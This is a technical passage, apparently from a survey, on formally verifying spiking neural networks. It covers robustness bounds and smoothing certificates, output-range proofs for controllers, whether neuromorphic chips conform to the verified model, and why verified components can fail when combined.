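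Liang and colleagues' second method, S-CROWN, uses linear inequalities instead of two separate intervals, which keeps some of the connection between a spike and the reset that follows it. If s is 1 when B fires at step 1 and 0 when it doesn't, the carried-over potential lies between 0.95·(1−s) and 1−s, so it is 0 after a spike and at least 0.95 otherwise. Combined with the corresponding inequality for the next spike, s′, this gives s′ ≤ 1.25·(1−s). B therefore can't fire at both steps, which S-IBP could not prove. But the lower limit on s′ is still 0, so S-CROWN can't prove that B must fire at one of them.

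These bounds certify different things for different inputs. In an image, each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and it spikes at a given step if its brightness exceeds a random number. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.5 and a disturbance can move it to anything between 0.4 and 0.6. The pixel always spikes if the random number is 0.3 and never spikes if it is 0.7. The disturbance can change the outcome only if the random number is between 0.4 and 0.6. The bounds therefore cover every image within the disturbance limit, but only for the random numbers used in that run.

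The guarantee is much weaker for recordings that already consist of spikes, because the user has to pick which entries may change before computing the bounds. Liang and colleagues say they can't guarantee robustness against every possible change to a given number of entries. With 10 input lines and 20 steps, a certificate for five chosen entries covers only 32 of the roughly 2.6 billion spike trains that up to five changes can produce.

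Liang and colleagues mainly use their bounds for certified training, which computes the bounds for each example and adjusts the weights so that the correct label still scores highest in the worst case the bounds allow. Their best result, on image data sets that include MNIST, is a 37.7 per cent reduction in attack error with a 3.7 per cent loss of accuracy on undisturbed inputs. They measure attack error by running attacks against the trained network, so this result shows that training with the bounds helps, but not how many images the network is provably robust on.

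### Certificates from random spikes

The randomness of a rate code makes the methods above awkward, but it can also be the basis of a certificate. Randomised smoothing, a technique from conventional networks, adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy version and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input barely alters which noisy versions are likely, so it can't change the vote much. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks* (Mukhoty, AlQuabeh et al., 2024) applies this idea to rate coding, where each pixel spikes at random with a probability equal to its brightness. *RSC-SNN* (2024) argues that rate coding and randomised smoothing are equivalent, and that this explains why rate-coded networks resist attacks.

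A simple version of the argument encodes two images with the same random numbers. At each step, the probability that a pixel spikes in one image but not the other equals the difference in its brightness between the two. Let D be the sum of these differences over all pixels and T the number of steps. The chance that the two spike trains differ anywhere is at most T·D. If the network gives the label "7" to a share p of the random encodings of the first image, it gives that label to at least a share p − T·D of the encodings of the second. The majority vote is therefore still "7" as long as p − T·D is above one half.

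Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. If 1,000 random encodings all give "7", the 3/n limit for random tests puts p above about 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence. The certificate is subject to the same uncertainty, which more samples can reduce but not remove.

With p = 0.997 and T = 10, the simple argument certifies changes only up to a D of just under 0.05, or 5 per cent of the brightness range of a single pixel. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 1 per cent gives a D of 7.84, more than 150 times that limit. A sharper analysis can certify changes larger than 0.05, but the example shows why a certificate is of little use unless its radius is stated.

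The method treats the network as a black box, so the network's size hardly matters. Mukhoty and colleagues report experiments on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, far more demanding than anything the solvers have handled. But the improvement in robust accuracy that they emphasise is empirical, like that of Liang and colleagues.

A smoothing certificate applies to the vote over many random encodings of an image, so a device that encodes each image once to save energy gets only a probability of the right answer. The certificate also protects only against changes made to the image before encoding. An event camera delivers spikes directly, with no random encoding step, so the certificate does not cover an attacker who shifts those spikes in time.

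Randomness also lowers accuracy. *RSC-SNN* describes accuracy on undisturbed images as still needing improvement. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu (2025), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding*, attribute the relatively poor performance of rate-coded networks on such images to input noise, and propose a less noisy code. A designer who adopts a different code can't simply keep the old certificate, because the certificate depends on how the spikes are drawn.

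### Controllers that should stay within a range

A controller outputs a number, such as a force, rather than a label, so label robustness is the wrong property to verify. In *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues check whether the output stays within a given range. They convert a conventional network to a spiking one with the same weights, then look for the shortest running time at which the spiking network is accurate and its output stays within range.

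Their spiking neurons send whole numbers. A neuron with threshold 1 and potential 4.6 sends a spike of size 4 and keeps the remaining 0.6 for the next step. The network's output is its average over all steps. In their small example, the spiking network outputs 4, 6, 4, 6, 5 and 5 over six steps, which averages 5. A conventional network with the same weights outputs 5.1. More steps generally bring the two outputs closer but take more time, and the controller has to finish before its next command is due.

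The safe range comes from the conventional network, which Gupta and colleagues assume to be safe. They use the tool POLAR-Express to compute the outputs that this network can produce after a single control step from a stated set of starting conditions. Then they increase the number of steps from 1 upwards. At each setting they check three things, in order of cost:

1. The mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs on sample inputs is below a chosen limit.
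2. None of 500 random inputs drives the spiking network out of the range.
3. No input at all does so.

For the last check, the proof, Gupta and colleagues write the network as a mixed-integer linear program (a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers) and use the solver Gurobi to search for an input that violates the range.

| Controller | Neurons per layer | Most steps allowed | Result |
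|---|---|---|---|
| Linear inverted pendulum | 4, 10, 1 | 25 | Proved within range at 10 steps (0.07 s) |
| Double pendulum | 4, 25, 25, 2 | 25 | Proved within range at 6 steps (3.7 s) |
| Single pendulum | 2, 25, 25, 1 | 20 | Out of range at every setting from 4 to 20 steps |
| Cruise control, 3 hidden layers | 5, 20, 20, 20, 1 | 5 | Out of range at 3, 4 and 5 steps |
| Cruise control, 5 hidden layers | 5 inputs, 1 output | 5 | Out of range at 3, 4 and 5 steps |

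Random inputs had already exposed the three failures, so no proof was needed to find them. The failures also show why accuracy alone is not enough. The single-pendulum controller should never output more than −0.543. At 19 steps, its average squared error was below 0.001, but its output could still reach −0.529. Running it longer didn't reliably help, since its output could reach −0.510 at 20 steps. A proof for one running time therefore doesn't apply to another, even a longer one.

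Gupta and colleagues show the same gap for the double pendulum, with a looser accuracy limit of 0.4. The network met that limit after three steps but still left the safe range, and it needed a fourth step to stay within it.

When a controller's output can leave its required range, the method computes the range it can reach, to within 0.001. The designer then decides whether that is acceptable. For the three-layer cruise controller at five steps, the upper end overshoots by 0.07, on a range about 0.73 wide. Whether such an overshoot matters depends on the car, as does whether an output within the range is safe.

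The two successful proofs are also narrow because, for the inverted pendulum, they cover only a region in which two of the four inputs vary and the other two are exactly 0. Once the controller acts and the pendulum moves, those two inputs will generally no longer be 0, so the proofs will no longer apply. Gupta and colleagues say they verify a single control step and leave the loop between controller and machine to future work.

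The encoding of rounding down also needs checking. It requires the potential to be at most A + 1 − ε, where A is the size of the spike and ε is meant to be a very small number. The search excludes any input that puts the potential inside the gap of width ε, so the solver could miss a violation there. (The article gives ε as −∞, which would switch the constraint off and cause false alarms instead, but this is probably a misprint.) The gap is unlikely to matter in practice, but a designer who wants a strict proof has to rule it out.

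### The gap to conventional networks

Gupta and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison between conventional and spiking controllers of equal size. POLAR-Express computed an output range for all five conventional controllers. For the converted cruise controller with five hidden layers, finding the reachable range at a single setting took up to 23,919 seconds (6.6 hours). The comparison is rough because POLAR-Express may return a range somewhat wider than the true one, while the search on the spiking controller is nearly exact. Gupta and colleagues also tried the 2023 encoding, which did not scale to their controllers.

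Part of the difference is that spiking networks run over many time steps. Conventional controllers like these use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A verifier must consider two cases for each unit, so 50 hidden units give 50 two-way choices. A spiking network of the same size that runs for 20 steps gives 1,000, one per neuron per step, and the choices at one step affect those at the next.

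The threshold accounts for the rest. A rectified linear unit never amplifies the uncertainty in its input, so the bounds will usually be tight enough for a proof if the disturbance is small enough. A spiking neuron can amplify uncertainty without limit at its threshold, where an uncertainty of only 0.001 in its potential makes its output uncertain by 1. If even one neuron in a spiking network is very close to its threshold, shrinking the disturbance may not help until it is practically zero.

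Das calls α,β-CROWN a fast and scalable verifier for conventional networks and attributes its performance to optimised linear bounds. Verifiers of this kind split a problem in two whenever the bounds are inconclusive, for instance by treating a unit's positive and negative inputs separately, and then compute tighter bounds for each half. S-CROWN already supplies linear bounds for spiking neurons. Splitting on whether an undecided neuron fires would remove the worst of the looseness in these bounds, because the reset is known exactly in each half. For neuron B, a single split at step 1 recovers both of its true spike trains. A network with hundreds of undecided neurons would need many such splits, so training that keeps potentials away from the threshold may help verification as much as a better solver would.

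## Does the chip compute the network that was verified?

A proof about a spiking network applies to the network's equations, whereas a chip has registers of limited width, routers that can become congested and, in some designs, transistors that all differ slightly. Conformance means agreement between the verified model and the hardware or software that runs. Without it, the proof does not apply to the network in use. Conformance can fail at any step from the trained weights to the silicon.

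| Step | What can differ | What designers can prove or check |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights | Neurons fire too often, too rarely or never | The property itself, for the rounded network |
| Translating the neuron model | The order of leak, threshold test and reset | That both update rules give the same result |
| Assigning neurons to cores | Missing or misdirected connections | That the chip's routing tables describe the same network |
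| Delivering spikes | Lost or late spikes, or a complete standstill | Delivery and absence of deadlock |
| Designing the circuits | Overflow, or a wrong threshold comparison | Properties of the circuit description, and its equivalence to the gates |
| Manufacture and use | Defects, mismatch, ageing | Only tests, calibration and monitoring |

### Rounding and the order of addition

A digital chip stores each weight in a limited number of bits. With two bits after the binary point, it can hold only multiples of 0.25, so neuron B's weight of 0.6 becomes 0.5. If the chip also rounds the leftover potential down, the potential goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and stays there, so the neuron never fires. With three bits, the weight becomes 0.625, the potential goes from 0.625 to 0.875 to 1.0, and the neuron fires at every third step as intended.

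CogSpike's rounding can invalidate a proof because the real network keeps its exact weights. A chip that rounds runs the rounded network, so the designer should verify that network. This is practical because model checkers and SMT solvers handle whole numbers exactly.

Floating-point arithmetic, which conventional processors use to simulate spiking networks, is harder to handle because the result can depend on the order of addition. For example, a neuron with threshold 1 might receive ten simultaneous spikes, each with weight 0.1. In standard double precision, adding the weights one at a time gives 0.9999999999999999, so the neuron does not fire. Adding them in pairs and then summing the five results gives exactly 1, so it fires.

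*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that proofs about conventional networks may not hold once the networks are deployed. Verifiers bound the exact mathematical output, but the deployed program may add numbers in a different order or at a different precision. The team built networks whose behaviour changes with such details, and the networks fooled every verifier tested. An attacker has to plant such a backdoor, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks go wrong. Rounding can also make the verifier itself unsound, as *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) demonstrated for two tools. Szász and colleagues mention that fixed-point arithmetic might make proofs about deployed networks sound, because its rounding error is bounded. Many digital neuromorphic chips already use fixed-point arithmetic.

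Chips restrict other parameters too. According to Nengo's *Release history*, Loihi supports only powers of two for the lower limit on a neuron's potential, so a proof that assumes a limit of −100 does not describe a neuron on that chip.

### One network on several platforms

Pedersen, Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation*, created a common format for spiking networks and ran the same networks on seven simulators and four digital chips. A single LIF neuron emitted the same number of spikes on every platform that supported it, and the spike times mostly matched. The results for trained networks varied more across platforms.

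| Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, handwritten digits | 95.4% (Speck) | 98.5% (Sinabs) |
| Recurrent, Braille letters, threshold subtracted at reset | 71.4% (Rockpool) | 93.6% (Norse, SpiNNaker2) |
| Recurrent, Braille letters, reset to zero | 48.6% (Loihi 2) | 95.0% (snnTorch) |

The platforms differ in whether a neuron tests its threshold before or after applying the leak. If neuron B tests first, it fires at every third step. If the leak also halves the newly arrived input before the test, the potential rises through 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525 but never exceeds 0.6, so the neuron never fires. The effect is much smaller in a neuron that leaks slowly.

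Loihi 2 also emits each spike one step later than most of the other platforms. These delays add up in a loop, although Pedersen and colleagues write that the extra step matters only if the network uses absolute spike times. Under the simplified rules for the negative loop, each neuron responds after one step and the activator repeats 1100. If each neuron takes two steps, the activator repeats 11110000 and the proved property is false. Accumulated delays might explain part of the poor result on Loihi 2, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm this.

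Intel's Lava simulator reproduces Loihi 2 bit for bit, according to Pedersen and colleagues. Verifying the simulator's update rule instead of the textbook equations therefore leaves a much smaller difference between the verified network and the one the chip computes.

### Overflow

Suppose a neuron with threshold 100 stores its potential in an 8-bit signed register, which holds whole numbers from −128 to 127. Three inputs of weight 50 spike together, so the correct sum is 150. If the register wraps around, it holds 150 − 256 = −106, and the neuron stays silent when it should fire. A saturating register stops at 127, so the neuron fires.

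Saturation can also cause errors that wrapping avoids. Suppose inputs of weight 100, 50 and −50 arrive in that order. The correct sum is 100, so the neuron should fire. The saturating register goes to 100, then to 127 instead of 150, then to 77, and the neuron does not fire. The wrapping register goes to 100, then −106, then back to 100, and the neuron fires. If the inputs arrive in the order 50, −50, 100, both registers give the right answer. Whether a saturating neuron fires can therefore depend on the order in which spikes arrive within a step, which the LIF equations do not represent.

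Designers can avoid both problems by proving that the register is wide enough. A silent neuron carries over less than r·τ, where r is the leak factor and τ the threshold, so its next potential stays below r·τ plus the sum of its positive weights. With r = 0.5, the bound in the example is 50 + 150 = 200, so a 9-bit register, which holds values up to 255, is wide enough. Negative potentials need a separate bound because inhibition can build up over many steps. If the negative weights add up to −N, the potential stays above −N/(1−r). For N = 60, that is −120 when r = 0.5 but −600 when r = 0.9.

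Real chips have such limits. The source code of Nengo's Loihi emulator reproduces overflow in registers of 23 bits plus a sign.

### Proofs about the circuit

Engineers describe a digital chip in a language such as Verilog, specifying what each register holds after the next clock tick. They can attach properties to this description. *Let a Neural Network be Your Invariant* (2025) points out that chip-design companies sell model checkers for such properties, and that these tools have been optimised for decades. For a spiking neuron, the basic property is that the spike output is 1 exactly when the full sum reaches the threshold.

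If one circuit updates many neurons in turn (up to 1,024 in a Loihi core, as reported at ISQED, a chip design conference), the designer also has to prove that updating one neuron doesn't change the stored potentials of the others. A single proof can cover all 1,024 if the model checker tracks the potential of one neuron without fixing which one.

Tools then translate the description into logic gates, and later changes for speed or power can alter the gates again. SoC Labs' *Logical verification* describes logic equivalence checking as a mathematical proof that two representations of a circuit agree. This check can show that properties verified for the description also hold for the gates.

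Industry uses these methods widely. *Formal Property Verification of the Digital Section*, for example, describes a chip for measuring very small currents whose digital part engineers verified mainly by proving properties. Published proofs about neuromorphic chips are rare, however, and none appears to cover a complete commercial chip. The published work relies mostly on simulation:

- **TrueNorth.** IBM's chip has a million neurons and 5.4 billion transistors. Its designers aimed for a one-to-one match between hardware and software, according to *TrueNorth*. Modha, of IBM, writes that the chip matched the simulator Compass spike for spike, and that the team used this match to check the chip's logic. Such a comparison covers the runs that the team tried.
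- **PRONTO.** Matinizadeh and Das, in *An Open-Source and Extensible Framework for Fast Prototyping and Benchmarking*, offer a common test program because the field had no uniform one. It feeds data to a simulated circuit and measures accuracy, on six data sets in their study. Equal accuracy is weak evidence of conformance, since two networks that are each right 90 per cent of the time can disagree on up to 20 per cent of inputs.
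- **A small open design.** *Design and Development of a Neuromorphic Silicon Suite* (2026) reports 99 hand-written tests of four circuit blocks, all passed. They include the saturation limits of a LIF neuron, which is where an overflow error would be likely to show up.

The open-source project SC-NeuroCore claims to go further, but its documentation is the only evidence for the claims below. The project's *Tutorial 52* describes an equivalence proof for one LIF neuron. A solver feeds the same arbitrary inputs to the neuron circuit and a reference circuit, and searches for any difference in spikes or potentials within 30 clock cycles. The proof leaves out refractory periods, weight multiplication and connections between neurons. The tutorial says the circuit matches the project's Python simulation, but the reference circuit is also written in Verilog, so someone still has to show that the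 reference matches the Python code.

The overflow check printed in SC-NeuroCore's *Formal Verification Flow* cannot detect overflow. It asserts that a 16-bit signed register always holds a value between −32,768 and 32,767, but every value that fits in such a register lies in that range, including the wrong value left by an overflow. The −106 in the 8-bit example would pass the same kind of check. A useful assertion would compute the sum in a wider register and compare that sum with the limits.

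SC-NeuroCore's *Tutorial 60* claims to verify timing properties for all inputs within bounds, but its examples only test a single recorded set of spikes. SC-NeuroCore's more careful *Network Formal Verification* describes assertions about a small generated network, with three inputs and two outputs in its example. It states that these assertions do not replace validation of a particular model, comparison with simulation, or evidence from hardware synthesis (the translation into logic gates). If the proof tool isn't installed, the automated check can still pass because the files are correctly formatted, so a user has to look for the solver's own result.

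### Getting spikes to the right neuron

A network has to fit the chip's cores. Each TrueNorth core has 256 neurons and about 64,000 synapses, or 256 inputs per neuron, according to eeNews Europe's *IBM neurocomputer detailed*. A neuron that reads all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit doesn't fit. The designer can split it into several neurons that each read some of the pixels and feed another neuron, but they send spikes rather than exact potentials, so the result is a new network that needs its own proof. When no neuron has to be split, conformance is easier to establish because a program can read back the chip's routing tables and weights and compare each connection with the original network.

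The on-chip network then has to deliver every spike once to each of its destinations, in the right time step. A lost or late spike can keep a neuron from firing.

Packets can also block each other permanently. Suppose router A's buffer is full of packets for router B, while B's is full of packets for A. Neither can accept a packet until it has sent one, so both wait forever. This deadlock can happen even if every neuron circuit is correct.

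In *Formal verification of a deadlock detection algorithm*, Verbeek and Schmaltz (2011) used the theorem prover ACL2 to prove that an algorithm for finding such deadlocks is correct. The algorithm covers networks with wormhole switching, in which a packet travels in pieces and can occupy several routers at once. The work concerns on-chip networks in general, so a designer would have to model the routers of a particular neuromorphic chip before applying it.

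Many neuromorphic chips are partly asynchronous, meaning that their circuits exchange signals when ready instead of following a common clock. *Verification of Building Blocks for Asynchronous Circuits* (Verbeek and Schmaltz, 2013) derives solver problems from circuits made of standard asynchronous parts to help rule out deadlock. Verbeek and Schmaltz stress that deadlock has to be checked for the circuit as a whole. Galois' *Flow Equivalence* describes proofs that an asynchronous design passes the same sequence of values through its registers as a clocked one, and acknowledges that a gap remains between the verified model and the silicon.

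Moreira points out in *Formal Computation Models in Neuromorphic Computing* that arrival times affect the result in a spiking network, unlike in common models of parallel computation. The same sequence of values can therefore produce a different result if the values arrive at different times, so Moreira calls for new verification methods.

Loihi reduces the problem with barrier synchronisation, in which the cores wait for one another before starting the next time step. If all spikes arrive before the barrier opens and no register saturates, their order within the step doesn't matter. But step length can vary with traffic, so any guarantee in seconds also needs a proved minimum step length.

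### Why mixed-signal chips need statistics

A mixed-signal chip has no register that holds a neuron's exact potential. *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (Grübl, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2019) explains how the designers of BrainScaleS-2 checked a chip with 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses.

The chip's designers tested its digital part by simulation. The same control program can run on the simulated design and on the finished chip, which makes the results easy to compare, and the simulator reports an error if the design violates an assertion during a run. The designers checked timing more systematically. The signals that deliver a spike to the analog circuits must arrive within 200 picoseconds of each other, and the calculated spread was about 190 picoseconds in the slowest case.

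For the analog part, the team simulated manufacturing variation by giving each copy of a circuit its own random deviations, then calibrated every copy as they would a real one. In one example, they simulated 128 copies of a synapse driver, the circuit that passes spikes to a row of synapses. They used a binary search to find the best value for the 4-bit setting that corrects each driver's offset. Calibration made the offsets much more alike, and the offsets of the manufactured circuits had distributions very similar to the simulated ones. Grübl and colleagues note that the simulation depends on the manufacturer's transistor models.

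The errors follow a distribution, so an exact theorem becomes a statement about probability. Neuron B fires at every third step only if its weight w is large enough to reach the threshold at the third step (1.75w ≥ 1) but too small to reach it at the second (1.5w < 1), so w must lie between 0.571 and 0.667. Suppose a chip has 512 copies of neuron B, whose weights are independent and normally distributed around 0.6.

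| Standard deviation of the weight | Expected neurons with the wrong pattern | Chance that all 512 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94 | Practically 0 |
| 2% | 4.4 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.0005 | 99.95% |

These spreads are illustrative, not measurements of BrainScaleS-2. A designer can still prove the property exactly for every weight between 0.572 and 0.666, then measure whether each neuron on the chip lies in that range. Temperature and ageing can later move a neuron out of the range, so the designer has to repeat the measurement.

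Memristors, which store a weight as an electrical conductance, introduce another error. Spyrou and colleagues explain that a memristor set to zero still lets some current through. If each supposedly absent connection contributes 0.5 per cent of the neuron's firing threshold, 200 simultaneous spikes on such connections make the neuron fire.

### Faults after manufacture

A chip that conforms at first can stop doing so when a component fails. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight of 50 changes it to 51 if the bit is the lowest, 114 if it is the second highest, and −78 if it is the sign bit. In the fault experiments that Spyrou and colleagues survey, errors in the highest bits did the most damage, and neurons that fired constantly were far more harmful than dead ones. Faults in the output layer were the worst. Experiments on a programmable chip showed that an error in the routing memory can produce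 a completely different network.

Manufacturers look for such faults with special test inputs. Most of the methods in the survey need tens to hundreds of tests, each as long as one ordinary run of the network. A newer method trains a single input only as long as a few data samples, which the chip can store and replay when idle. Built-in monitors can also check individual neurons, for instance by raising an alarm if a neuron's potential stays above the threshold for more than two clock cycles. High fault coverage means the tests detect most of the faults on the engineers' list, so they may miss a kind of fault that nobody listed.

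*Model-Based Approach Towards Correctness Checking of Neuromorphic Computing Systems* (Mishra, Das and Kandasamy, 2024) presents a method for monitoring a chip while it runs. The method trains models to predict features of each neuron's spike train under normal conditions. A software monitor compares the predictions with the observed spikes and uses the differences to detect and locate faults. The abstract reports high fault coverage but gives no figure, and the experiments used the simulator CARLSim, not a physical chip.

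This is closer to a continuous conformance check than a factory test is, but the predictions are learned and can be wrong. If a monitor checks 100 neurons every second and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, it raises eight or nine false alarms a day. A less sensitive monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more real faults. The monitor also detects a fault only after the spikes have changed, and by then a pump may already have released a dose.

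Repairs can also invalidate a proof because they change the network that was verified, even if they preserve its accuracy. Spyrou and colleagues describe chips that switch off a faulty neuron, set a damaged weight to zero or adjust a threshold to restore the firing rate.

### Chips that keep learning

Some neuromorphic chips change their weights during use. A common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), typically strengthens a connection when an input spike arrives shortly before the neuron fires and weakens it when the spike arrives shortly after. BrainScaleS-2 has on-chip processors that can rewrite the weights with any program the user supplies.

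Suppose neuron B's weight starts at 0.6 and each strengthening adds 0.02. The proof that B stays silent for at least two steps after a spike holds for weights below 0.667. After three increases the weight is 0.66 and the property still holds. After the fourth the weight is 0.68, the potential two steps after a spike can reach 0.68 + 0.34 = 1.02, and the proof no longer applies.

Learning can also cause an overflow. Three weights of 40 add up to 120, which fits in a wrapping 8-bit register and makes a neuron with threshold 100 fire. If learning raises each weight to 43, the sum of 129 wraps to −127, so strengthening the connections stops the neuron from firing.

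A chip may update its weights many times a second, while some robustness proofs for small trained networks took hours, so repeating the proof after every update can be impractical. A more practical approach is to let the chip learn on a copy of the weights and switch to the new ones only after they pass verification. The designer can also stop the learning before the final proof, but then the device no longer adapts.

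To keep learning active, the designer needs an invariant, a condition that every update preserves. For neuron B, it could be that the weight never exceeds 0.66. The proof must then show that the neuron has the property for every weight up to 0.66, and that the learning circuit never stores a larger one. The second requirement is a simple safety property of a register. BrainScaleS-2 hardware enforces a crude limit of this kind, because each synapse stores its weight in 6 bits, so the weight can take only 64 values whatever the learning program does.

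A limit on each weight isn't always enough. If neuron B had three inputs with weights of up to 0.66 each, the weights could add up to 1.98 and B could fire at every step. The invariant would have to limit the sum of the weights, so the learning circuit would need to check all of a neuron's weights before changing one. For a trained network, the designer would have to prove robustness for every combination of weights that learning can reach. That is a much larger problem than proving it for fixed weights, which is already hard for solvers.

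## Why do verified parts not add up to a verified network?

Two neurons with correct proofs can fail once one feeds the other, even on a chip that carries out the LIF equations exactly. For example, neurons A and B both have a threshold of τ = 1 and a leak factor of r = 0.5, but A has a weight of 0.7 and B has a weight of 0.6. Under constant input, A fires at every second step and B at every third. A short proof for each neuron shows that it satisfies the specification "under constant input, the neuron keeps firing for ever".

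A now receives the constant input, and B receives only A's spikes. The table leaves out the time a spike takes to travel from A to B, which would only shift B's columns.

| Step | A's potential | A's output | B's potential | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.7875 | 0 |

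B's potential leaks twice between spikes, so its peaks climb towards 0.6/(1 − 0.25) = 0.8 and never reach the threshold. B never fires.

Both proofs are correct, but B's proof assumes a spike at every step, G(x = 1), while A's guarantees only that another spike always comes eventually, GF(y = 1). Summarizing both results as "this neuron keeps firing" leaves out how often the neuron fires. The Coq theorem about filters shows that a one-input neuron whose weight is below its threshold never fires at two consecutive steps, so no such neuron can give B a spike at every step.

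Changing B's weight doesn't solve the problem. A neuron that receives a spike every d steps fires only if w > τ(1 − r^d), so B needs a weight above 0.75 to respond to A at all, but it needs a weight between 0.571 and 0.667 to fire at every third step under constant input. Swapping the neurons doesn't help either. If B drives A, A's potential stays below 0.7/(1 − 0.125) = 0.8, so A never fires.

The same arrangement can work with a slower leak. If r = 0.9, a neuron with weight 0.6 fires at every second step under constant input, and one with weight 0.42 fires at every third. Connected in series in either order, they produce one spike every six steps. The lack of output that De Maria and colleagues expect from one of the two orders therefore also depends on the parameters.

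An extra circuit can also give B the constant input that its proof assumes. If A's spikes travel to a delayer along two paths, one of which takes a step longer, the delayer sends B a spike at every step.

### Coupled archetypes

The 2022 article by De Maria and colleagues reports what happens when one archetype feeds another or sits inside it. Some couplings are harmless. If n delayers precede a negative loop and the input is constant, the activator starts n steps later and then repeats 1100 as before. The loop's theorem requires a start from rest and a spike at every step, which the delayers provide by sending nothing for n steps and then spiking at every step.

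The same delayers have a larger effect between the activator and the inhibitor. In *Modelling and Formal Verification of Neuronal Archetypes Coupling*, De Maria, L'Yvonnet and colleagues (2017) give the activator's output with n delayers as n + 2 ones followed by n + 2 zeros, repeated forever. The period grows from 4 steps to 2n + 4 because the activator's spikes now inhibit it n + 2 steps later. If a device used the loop as a clock, three delayers would lengthen each cycle from 4 steps to 10.

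That formula holds only for suitable weights. Suppose the activator has a threshold and external weight of 1, a leak factor of 0.5 and an inhibitory weight of −0.4. During inhibition, its potential at successive steps is 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05. In the plain loop the inhibition lasts two steps, so the activator stays silent throughout and its output repeats 1100, as the Coq theorem guarantees. With one delayer in the loop, the inhibition lasts three steps and the activator fires at the third. Its output then repeats 11100, not the 111000 given by the formula. The weights meet every condition of the theorem, but the theorem does not apply here because it covers only the loop without a delayer.

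Adding delayers to one side of a contralateral inhibition circuit makes it take longer to settle. De Maria and colleagues let neuron N1 inhibit N2 through n delayers, while N2 inhibits N1 directly but more weakly. For several choices of the weights, they found that N1 wins only after n + 1 oscillations of n + 2 steps each. In the first oscillation, N1 fires once and then stays silent for n + 1 steps, and in each later one it fires for one step longer. The circuit therefore takes 6 steps to settle with one delayer and 56 steps with six.

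The group also mapped which pairs of inhibitory weights produce a winner within four steps. Adding one delayer enlarged the region with no winner. The deadline may explain part of this growth, because a circuit that settles after six steps counts as a failure. The group was surprised that N1 won more often within the four steps, even though its inhibition arrives late.

Plain inhibition is the most worrying case. De Maria and colleagues had verified that the inhibited neuron eventually falls silent under constant input. When they drove the circuit with repeating patterns and kept the weights unchanged, the property held only for constant input. Stronger inhibition restored it for other patterns, and the group classified every pattern shorter than eight steps by how much inhibition it needed. The number of spikes does not determine a pattern's class, since 0110100 and its mirror image 0010110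 both contain three spikes but fall into different classes.

Suppose an inhibited neuron has a threshold of 1, a leak factor of 0.5 and a constant input of weight 1. With an inhibitory weight of −1, the two inputs cancel whenever the inhibitor fires, but the neuron fires as soon as the inhibitor misses a step. With a weight of −2, the neuron builds up a negative potential that keeps it silent through one missed spike but not two in a row. An inhibitor that repeats 110110 therefore silences the neuron, while one that repeats 111100 does not, even though both fire four times in six steps.

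### When the parts do determine the whole

De Maria and colleagues remark that local properties are generally not preserved in the larger system. In *A Basic Compositional Model for Spiking Neural Networks*, Lynch and Musco (2018) prove that the external behaviour of a combined network depends only on the external behaviours of its parts, which may seem to contradict that remark.

The two claims are compatible because Lynch and Musco define a network's behaviour broadly, as the probabilities of all possible finite output trains for every infinite input train. The property "keeps firing under constant input" describes the response to only one input train. Anyone who knew the complete behaviours of A and B could work out that feeding A's output into B leads to silence under constant input, since A turns constant input into 010101... and B turns 010101... into silence.

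The theorem also covers networks that feed each other. Their dependence on each other is not circular, because what a neuron does at one step depends only on what happened at the step before. Given one step, the probability of any outcome at the next is therefore a product with one factor for each network, and repeating this calculation gives the behaviour of the pair.

The neurons in Lynch and Musco's model fire at random and store no potential, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to noisy LIF neurons. Lynch and Musco expect the result to extend to neurons with more internal state, but leave that to later work. Even then, nobody could in practice list a large network's response to every possible input, so verifiers prove a few properties instead. The next component may depend on behavior that those properties don't cover.

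### Feedback

Two parts that are quiet on their own can keep each other active when connected. In an example by Lynch and Musco, one network passes a spike from neuron x₁ through a hidden neuron to x₂, which also excites itself. A second passes spikes from x₂ back to x₁ through another hidden neuron. A neuron with one active input fires with probability 1 − δ, where δ is small.

Neither network keeps firing indefinitely after a single input spike. In the first, x₂ can keep itself firing for a while, but at every step it has a chance δ of stopping. In the second, the spike passes through and activity ends. When the two networks form a ring, one initial spike in x₁ or x₂ will very probably set off all four neurons and keep them firing for a long time. The ring gives x₂ two sources of excitation. If δ is 0.01 and both sources are active, the chance that x₂ fails to fire at a given step drops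 from one in a hundred to about one in a million.

An engineer who had checked each network for runaway activity would have found none. The statement "activity dies out once the input stops" describes each part well enough, but in the ring each part keeps supplying the other's input. A positive loop of two delayers behaves similarly without any randomness.

### Delay, shared hardware and approximation

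A component can also cause a failure just by delaying a signal. A neuron with threshold 1, leak factor 0.5 and two inputs of weight 0.6 fires if both spikes arrive together, since they add up to 1.2. If a designer inserts a delayer into one path, the first spike's contribution decays to 0.3 before the second adds 0.6, so the potential reaches only 0.9 and the neuron stays silent. This happens even though the delayer repeats its input one step late, as the theorem about it states.

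Separate proofs usually assume that each network runs alone on the chip. Suppose a router can deliver 1,000 spikes per time step and two networks each send at most 600. A proof that every spike arrives on time is correct for either network alone. Together they can send 1,200, in which case 200 spikes arrive late unless the chip lengthens the step. The networks' equations don't include the router, so proofs about them can't reveal this conflict. Lynch and Musco's rules for combining networks prevent both from driving the same neuron, but their model has no routers either.

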